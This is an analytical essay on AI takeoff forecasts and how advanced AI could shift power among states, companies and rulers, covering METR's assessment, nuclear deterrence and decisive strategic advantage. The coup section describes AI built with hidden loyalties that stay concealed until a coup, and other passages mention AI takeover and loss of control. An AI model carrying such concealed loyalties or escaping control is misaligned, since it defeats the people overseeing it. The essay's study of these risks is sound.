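Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, doubts this but concedes that it is possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that. Even if the bend is real, self-improvement may have contributed little to it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to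 long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Progress that depends on ever larger investment could still slow for the reason Ord gives.

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

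The superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. They pointed to the long record of failed predictions about AI and doubted that more data and computing power would be enough without new ideas. They also expected regulation or public opposition to slow development if AI became dangerous, and thought killing every human would be extremely hard even for a very capable system.

This last argument is about extinction and doesn't make rapid progress any less likely. The historical argument is stronger, since people have been predicting human-level AI within a generation ever since the field began. But the fact that those predictions were wrong doesn't show how close human-level AI is now, and forecasters could have tested their scepticism against each year's results.

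### How earlier forecasts have fared

Sceptics have the worse record at forecasting AI benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks checked by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. The Institute has since said that the median expert on its 2026 panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

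thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000. Mathematicians will want to confirm that the program states the right theorem, but no forecaster in 2022 seems to have anticipated anything like this.

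Hanson's forecasts also look poor. Around 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and typical answers were 5–10%. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. The method assumed steady progress, but progress has since sped up.

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that the curve of falling prediction error showed no break or acceleration. OpenAI's figures seem to show one beginning about three months later. His curve could not have revealed such a break, because he calculated it from the growth of computing power and an established scaling law instead of measuring it. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

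People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by the summer of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this had not happened. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, down from 210 days historically, but this was far from a leap. He then seems to have overcorrected. thezvi notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

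*AI 2027* also overestimated early progress. In early 2026 its authors checked its predictions for 2025 and calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's date was close to the year the team thought most likely, but that Kokotajlo's median was already later when they published. A single year can be the most likely one and still be less likely than all the later years together. Many readers probably missed this, partly because the title names a single year.

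Sceptics were mostly wrong about tasks with clear right answers, such as exams and competition problems. On the messier research tasks at OpenAI, Naam finds that the gap between *AI 2027*'s forecasts and actual progress is still growing. The sceptics' mistakes are a good reason for them to bring forward their dates for AGI, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over research, because no benchmark has tested that yet.

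### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. They calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

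The group now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland had previously forecast that this would happen in about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

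It reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up from each added point of capability | July or December 2027 |
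| The group's full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use data from one company over about a year. The full model gave later dates when the group also required its runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. A model that gave the observed result a chance of under 4% may have the wrong structure, and selecting the runs that happen to match doesn't correct that. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach firm conclusions about where the model had failed.

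Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the doubling implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. She noted that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to provide half of that progress, and the total doubles while computing power grows at the old rate, progress in algorithms has to triple.

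Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, in which case making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raised this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and noted that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. If each speed-up keeps leading to another, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to extreme superintelligence within a year.

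Her calculation makes the achievement so far look larger. But the assumption behind it also makes a software explosion harder, because only labour's share of the research effort then counts towards the loop, as Whitfill and Wu showed.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in economic terms, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones calls such near-term fears an outlier even among people who worry about extinction, most of whom think the danger is a few years away.

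The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats top experts at everything. An AI may need data from medicine, law or diplomacy that programming skill cannot produce, and METR's report contains no evidence on whether it does. Tadepalli also suspects that growth in computing power for experiments, as distinct from training, explains a good part of the speed-up. If so, the estimate of 1.7 and the estimated chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are both too high.

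OpenAI's own figures, published on 18 November, gave the sceptics more support. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows its agents succeeding at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is a large gain in seven months, but agents that fail at more than half of these tasks are still far from replacing research staff.

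The AI Futures Project made its forecast eight days before these figures appeared. Two leading companies with similar tools now seem to be speeding up by very different amounts, which a general law of self-improvement would not predict. Anthropic may be ahead, or its baseline may have been unusually slow, as METR suggested. The best way to find out is to measure both companies by the same method over the same months, but nobody outside them has the data.

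## How AI capability becomes power, and who would hold it

If a company builds AI that outperforms the best human researchers, its home country will become more powerful only after somebody uses the AI to make discoveries, turns them into products and weapons, manufactures these in large numbers, and gets businesses and armed forces to change how they work. Each step takes time, which rivals can use to catch up.

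*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. AGI would add to a country's power only if it could do valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow. The last two could easily weaken the country that got AGI first.

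### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the early steps could be very quick. They calculate that a century of technological progress would fit into a decade if total research effort, human and artificial, grew about 600-fold in that time, nearly doubling every year. The figure allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work.

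They then estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it matched the effort of all human researchers. When they wrote, in early 2025, the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips for running them grew 2.5-fold and each system needed about a tenth as much computing power as the year before. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger, AI does not speed up its own development, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years that is a ten-millionfold increase, enough in their model for more than 300 years' worth of progress.

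Research also needs laboratories and experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. They expect AI to put enormous effort into designing the most useful experiments, to replace some with simulations and to get more out of old data. But their conclusion depends heavily on their allowance for experiments, which is a guess. If thinking is a poor substitute for laboratory work, as it may be for chips, more thinking would soon add little.

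Their century of progress is also an average across all fields. They point out that the average could still be reached if medicine and particle physics made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields advanced far enough. This is a fair defence of the claim about technology, but it weakens the link to national power, because a defence ministry would get far more from a century's progress in materials and engines than in pure mathematics.

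Governments would struggle with such a pace even if they liked the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history from 1925 onwards running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

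### Factories that build factories

At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI could control robots skilled enough to replace nearly all manual workers, the robots could mine materials, assemble more robots and build more factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. Judging by how long factories and robots take to build today, they think output could double every few years or even every few months. Energy would not limit this growth for some time, since the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times what people use now.

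Robot production would probably grow slowly at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first good ones, but mass production could then make robots much cheaper, as it did with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

Such growth would favour states that save and build the most. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and each year their machines produce goods worth as much as the machines themselves. The first country spends 20% of its output on new machines and the second 40%. If the machines don't wear out, the first economy grows by 20% a year and the second by 40%, so after ten years the second is about 4.7 times as large as the first.

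MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that authoritarian governments would have this advantage, because they can keep savings high and ignore environmental rules. China saves more than 40% of its national income, and the United States less than 20%. But savings rates can change quickly when the stakes are high. At the peak of the Second World War, the American government spent about 40% of national output on the war. Private investors would also have a strong reason to save more if a new machine paid for itself within a year. Democracies may find it harder to overcome local opposition to mines, power lines and factories.

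Growth is much slower in other models. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would then double about every 12 years instead of every 35. That could change the balance of power within a generation, but is unlikely to do so within one president's term.

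### The state that spreads a technology widest

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first brings much lasting power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every part of an economy. One country can rarely keep all the important inventions in such a technology to itself. Ding argues that the country that gets the most businesses to use the technology gains the most, and that spreading it this widely takes a long time and requires many ordinary engineers.

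He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he argues, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use in many trades. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other new chemicals, but the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories.

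Japan is Jeffrey Ding's example of a challenge that failed. In the late twentieth century, many commentators expected Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics to threaten America's position. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that Japan's productivity kept pace with America's in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in the industries that used it heavily. The Soviet Union also produced important inventions, but it had no market institutions to spread them quickly.

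Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and Japan's economy had other troubles in the 1990s, including a collapse in property and share prices. But that collapse does not easily explain why the makers of computers did so much better than the users.

Based on his theory, Ding thinks American controls on chip exports reflect a mistaken belief that a country can lead by monopolising inventions, and he would prefer the government to encourage businesses to adopt AI. He expects China to adopt AI less effectively the more the Communist Party directs the process, because small and medium-sized businesses have to find their own uses for it.

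Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They studied the military effects of electricity and concluded that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly but only after a delay, and mostly helps those that can draw on a strong industrial base.

Armed forces also differ in how readily they adopt an innovation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes this to how much the innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers are also expensive, and a navy has to rebuild its training, tactics and promotions around aviation to use them well. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan used carriers to much greater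 effect in the Second World War. Very cheap innovations can spread unevenly too. The Provisional IRA, which had long-established methods, did not take up suicide bombing.

### What AGI would do for an army

In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He describes swarms of autonomous drones, impenetrable missile defences, new weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as destructive as existing ones, and hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces.

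Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is much more cautious. He accepts that AGI would give an army real advantages, but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate, partly because opponents in war try to be unpredictable. Against someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, even a perfect intelligence can expect to win only a third of the games. Weisiger's own example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because the Allies misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

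Weisiger considers cyberwar the most plausible area for a large advantage, but argues that even there AGI would have no reliable way into systems disconnected from all outside networks. Such isolation can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm got into an offline Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick. But damaging one plant after long preparation is very different from disabling a whole country's armed forces at once.

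AGI would also act faster than people, but Weisiger argues that armies quickly find defences against anything that works. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes an obvious target, so an army using AGI would constantly have to replace the machines it lost. Its success would depend on its factories as much as on its software. Even a military victory might not bring political control. The United States easily defeated the Iraqi army in 2003 but could not impose the government it wanted.

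These arguments are strongest when the two sides are only a few years apart. Weisiger himself cites the Iraq War as a warning to any army unprepared for modern battle. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of progress, a state two years behind could face an army that seems twenty years ahead, and good tactics might help it no more than they helped Iraq. The military value of AGI is hard to predict without knowing how large the gap will be when fighting starts.

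### If AI does the adopting

Ding and Horowitz both describe how people learn to use new tools. AI could do some of this learning itself. It could rewrite a company's software, train the staff and redesign a production line, so a shortage of engineers would matter less. Ding's theory would then explain less about which countries succeed. His point about monopolies might also fail if the leader kept its best model secret and used it to build a better one before rivals copied the first.

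Some obstacles would remain. A hospital may know how to automate a department and still need a regulator's permission, access to records and its doctors' agreement. Countries would differ less in technical skill and more in their laws, their politics and how much their people trusted AI.

Horowitz's theory should hold up better. Chips would still cost a lot, and senior officers might reject even a good plan if it made their own branch unnecessary. An AI adviser could design the reform, but somebody would still have to order it. A country building an automated force from scratch would have fewer careers to protect, and might overtake an older, larger military.

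Weisiger's argument depends even less on who the adopter is, because an enemy would still hide, disperse and look for weaknesses. But his account of innovation and response does depend on both sides being able to respond at a similar speed. If one side's research were ten times as fast, its opponent might find a defence against a new weapon only after that weapon was out of date.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled whether an early lead in AGI would fade or grow. In the model, two economies compete, and one has better AI, uses it more widely and owns more hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, use produces data for improving the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the lagging economy, which helps it catch up.

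Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about these forces. The gap closed in some, but in others the leader's feedback loops were so strong that even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to cause this, but usage data and reinvested profits could also do so. The country behind had the best chance of preventing such dominance if it acted while the gap was small.

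The results help reconcile the two sides, because the leading country's lead grows when AI spreads at home and shrinks when it spreads abroad. Ding's historical evidence is mostly about the first process, while people who expect rivals to catch up rely on the second. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably, so it largely leaves out the practical difficulties that Horowitz and Weisiger emphasise. It shows that a lasting lead is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is.

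### The United States, China and the middle powers

The United States would begin with an advantage in AI, since most of the leading companies are American. Jeffrey Ding also thinks the country is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends training more people in AI engineering through community colleges and certificate courses.

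CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, has not made it a guiding goal and may never do so. A focus on more ordinary uses of AI could serve China well if Ding's theory is right, although his research finds that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. An industrial explosion would help China more, because it has high savings and a huge manufacturing base. Which country would gain more therefore depends on whether software, adoption or factories are the main limit.

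Middle powers, such as Germany, Brazil and South Korea, have considerable diplomatic and economic influence but no leading AI programme. Larger states listen to them partly because they offer customers, skilled workers and products. If the leading economies automated most of their work, they would need foreign workers and suppliers much less, and middle powers' threats to stop trading would be less effective. Middle powers could still offer raw materials and military bases, but so could states without successful economies.

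A few middle powers supply something nobody else can. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which gives the Netherlands some influence over AI. That influence will last a long time if replacing the technology takes decades, as Ord suggests it might. But if superhuman AI finds a substitute in two years, the Netherlands will lose its influence when it needs it most.

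Most other middle powers would have to rely on a superpower, and supporting the eventual winner might not protect them. An ally that depended on American AI for its hospitals, tax office and army could hardly refuse an American demand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. This would give the host countries some leverage, because they could cut off the electricity. But the AI company could withhold its next model, and would probably suffer less from the dispute than a country that depended on its models.

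The leaders might also take resources that are still undervalued. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries or companies could buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, or build vast solar farms on the high seas. They might do this legally and still leave latecomers no way to catch up.

### Companies that own the models

Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas the American government owned the first atomic bombs and the factories that made them. The companies' managers decide who can use a new system, what it will refuse to do, and how long to keep it for their own research. They also know much more about it than government officials do. When METR examined Anthropic, the company decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

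Governments ultimately have stronger powers than AI companies. They can pass laws, seize buildings and arrest executives, and a data centre is hard to hide or move. But using these powers takes time. Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, and the Crown took over its rule in India only in 1858. In the early nineteenth century, the company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. A government that relied on a company's AI to run its departments might be even slower to act. A voluntary agreement would leave the company in charge of the technology.

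MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more extreme possibility, in which a company at the technological frontier uses an industrial explosion to build its own automated army. A government would probably notice the factories long before the army was ready. A company seems more likely to gain power gradually, as ministers come to depend on its advice and fear losing access to its best models. Foreign governments might also find it hard to tell whether they were dealing with the company or with its home government, since the company would be subject to that government's laws.

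### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes, run prisons and fire on crowds, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, in democracies as well as dictatorships. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the cooperation of many people. They describe three dangers. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone who helped build the AI could give it a loyalty that stayed hidden until a coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup.

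The makers of an automated army could guard against disloyalty by training it to refuse illegal orders, requiring several officials to approve its use, and letting outsiders test it for hidden loyalties. These precautions seem practical, but they would have to be in place before the army was, because a leader who already controlled loyal machines would have little reason to accept them. They also leave open the hard question of who decides what is legal during a constitutional crisis, when both sides claim to be the lawful government.

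Concentrated power within one state would also affect others. A ruler who did not have to send citizens to fight, or win the support of generals, could start a war at less political risk. Such a regime might also last much longer. The Soviet Union changed partly because a new generation of leaders stopped believing in the old methods. In a regime run with AI, AI officials could keep its founder's values unchanged, and AI surveillance could find dissenters early. Rival states that had hoped to outlast a hostile government might conclude that waiting was useless.

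### One leader or many developers

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) compares concentrated with dispersed development of AGI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote its eight scenarios for RAND and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose outcomes for impact rather than likelihood, so the number of bad scenarios is not evidence that a bad outcome is likely.

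| Outcome | Several developers in a close race | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Every outcome appears in both columns, so neither arrangement is safe in itself. With one leader, much depends on who it is, and a war could end the race, as it does in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". With several developers, no single developer's mistake or ambition decides everything, but groups other than states could become powerful enough to destabilise the world. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious AI malfunction halts development.

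The most attractive scenario for Washington, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", rests on demanding assumptions. Companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but defence keeps pace with attack. The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny their rivals chips and data. This combines the wide adoption that Ding recommends with the kind of export controls he criticises.

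Governments can partly influence whether AI has one leader or many. Pavel and colleagues note that strict controls on chips could keep the number of developers small, while a cheaper way to train AI could quickly increase it. Anyone who owns or steals a finished model could also copy it as easily as any other software, so a single leader could have many rivals very quickly.

Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power while everyone else loses it. They gave it no separate scenario because they thought such gains would usually favour one side. Middle powers have more reason to study it, since they could lose most of their influence even if neither superpower defeated the other.

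## Decisive strategic advantage: could one state dominate all the others?

A state that gained far more from AI than the rest might be able to dominate them all. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to his chapter on the subject, gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom also asked whether a project with this advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

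Decisive strategic advantage is a very high standard, and a state can have a large and valuable lead without meeting it. In the 1990s the United States had the world's largest economy and by far its strongest armed forces, but it could not have dictated terms to Russia or China.

### Five premises

The claim that AI could let one state dominate the world needs five premises:

1. One project gets ahead of all the others.
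2. Its lead grows during the takeoff.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal the result in time.
4. The new capability defeats other states' existing defences, including their nuclear forces.
5. Whoever controls the project is willing to use it in this way.

The conclusion fails if any of these is false. But they are not independent, because a very fast takeoff would widen the lead and give rivals less time to steal the technology or improve their defences.

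The first premise is the easiest to accept. Bostrom found that the leader in past technological races was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite about four months before the United States launched its own, and tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the first American test.

However, a project's lead does not automatically become a state's lead. Katja Grace notes that AI could become more capable than the rest of humanity put together without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies, as they would if a company sold its best system around the world. Christiano argues in the same guide that new technologies usually spread this way, since inventors earn more when more people use their inventions. In wartime, inventors have a reason to keep a technology from the enemy, but they still tend to share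 it with allies. Bostrom therefore needs a reason why AI would be an exception, and the main one he offers is the speed of the takeoff.

### What a four-month lead amounts to

Suppose a rival is following the same path as the leader, four months behind. The gap in their capabilities depends on how much the leader has improved in those four months, so the delay alone does not determine it.

| Leader's progress over the past four months | Leader's capability divided by the rival's |
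|---|---|
| Doubling at a rate of once a year | 1.26 |
| The same for three months, then one doubling in the fourth | 2.4 |
| Doubling every month | 16 |

The factor of 16 applies only if the leader has kept up the faster pace for all four months. If its takeoff began last week, the gap has barely changed.

If progress keeps accelerating, the gap grows even though the delay stays the same. In the accelerating version of the growth model, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a rival four months behind trails by a factor of about 1.6 at the start, 4.5 after 35 months and 26 after 42 months. But a minimum generation time limits the leader's advantage as well as its rate of improvement. If no doubling can take less than three months, the factor settles at about 2.5.

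Bostrom had this kind of acceleration in mind when he argued that a project just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Ord also warns, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that recursive self-improvement would widen the leader's gap over a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap would close if the leader's progress levelled off and the rival faced the same ceiling. The leader would then have perhaps a few months to use its advantage.

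These ratios compare capability, which is different from power. Capability has no agreed unit, so a factor of 16 on one scale may be a modest number of points on another. Even on a practical scale such as software efficiency, a sixteenfold lead means only that the leader can run 16 times as many AI workers on the same chips. If the rival has four times as many chips, the lead in AI workers falls to fourfold. A software lead may also leave the leader's stocks of missiles, ships and fuel unchanged.

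In 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. AI budgets have grown since then, and by the same reasoning a team with $50 billion would need a 200-fold jump. His threshold may also be too high, because a state does not have to outproduce the world to defeat its armies. A state that could shut down every rival's military communications might win with only a small share of world output.

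Power can also depend on thresholds. A search system that finds nine of an enemy's ten missile submarines is much better than one that finds five, but an attacker with either system would still have to expect nuclear retaliation. Finding the tenth might take only a small technical improvement but have enormous political consequences.

### Copying and stealing the lead

Open-weight models give one indication of how quickly others catch up. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

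The delay may be longer for the capabilities that matter most in a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because some testers run the open models through outside providers that can degrade the models' performance.

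None of these figures measures the gap between countries. Z.ai, which makes the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison, is Chinese, but American companies also publish weights, and a Chinese company could keep a better model private. Leading American companies also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. The figures suggest that a state with plenty of chips but no leading AI company could soon run something close to the best model from a few months earlier. They are weaker evidence about a takeoff, when the leader would have strong reasons to stop publishing research and selling access.

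Rivals could also steal technology that they cannot copy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner described security at American AI companies as so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. If China stole their algorithms, it could train its own models about as efficiently as the Americans. He expected the American advantage in algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times as large. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would help China even more, because it would not have to train one itself. It could then start its own intelligence explosion and might even overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

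China might not want to lead the AGI race. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Beijing could choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies do the expensive exploration, collect the results by espionage, and count on putting them to better use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

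That seems too confident for a fast takeoff. A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If the leader's systems go on doubling in capability every month and the thief's do not, the leader's will be eight times as capable after three months. To keep up, the thief would have to run its own research at a similar pace, which takes similar amounts of chips and electricity. Theft would therefore help China much more than it would help North Korea. An operation that takes a year to prepare would also come too late in a six-month takeoff, unless the spies are already in place.

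The third premise is thus doubtful at today's pace and becomes more plausible as the takeoff gets faster.

### The case that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons. To dominate all the others, the leading state would have to deal with eight nuclear arsenals if it had its own, and nine if it did not.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in AI would be decisive, and a lead of months might be. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its positions. If military research sped up as much as he expects, a short lead in AI could produce the same mismatch.

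Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which Aschenbrenner addresses separately. He expects better sensors and analysis to locate mobile land-based missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Huge numbers of tiny, stealthy drones could sabotage nuclear forces behind enemy lines. Missile defence would improve, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He adds that superintelligence might discover new methods, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.

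As evidence about missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles and drones carrying conventional explosives. Against 300 nuclear warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would let three through on average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead.

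An attacker that tried to destroy the weapons before launch would need similar perfection. It could combine a first strike with missile defences, which would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived. This is the most worrying version of the argument, because neither part would have to be perfect on its own. But the whole operation would still have to work the first time, and the attacker could lose a city if a single missile got through.

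### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon defends nuclear deterrence in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the relative size of two countries' forces matters much less. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite being far more powerful, has also not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons programme.

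On Fearon's account, AI would have to allow either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to undo this. He thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence, because the threatened state has many possible countermeasures:

| What AI might help an attacker do | Countermeasures Fearon lists |
|---|---|
| Find submarines and mobile launchers | Decoys and other deception; hiding weapons in new places |
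| Disable or take over the command system by hacking | Stricter separation from outside networks; printed tables of random codes |
| Shoot down missiles in flight | More missiles; decoys; missiles that change course unpredictably; delivery by other means |

Some of these have precedents. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent to sensors, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

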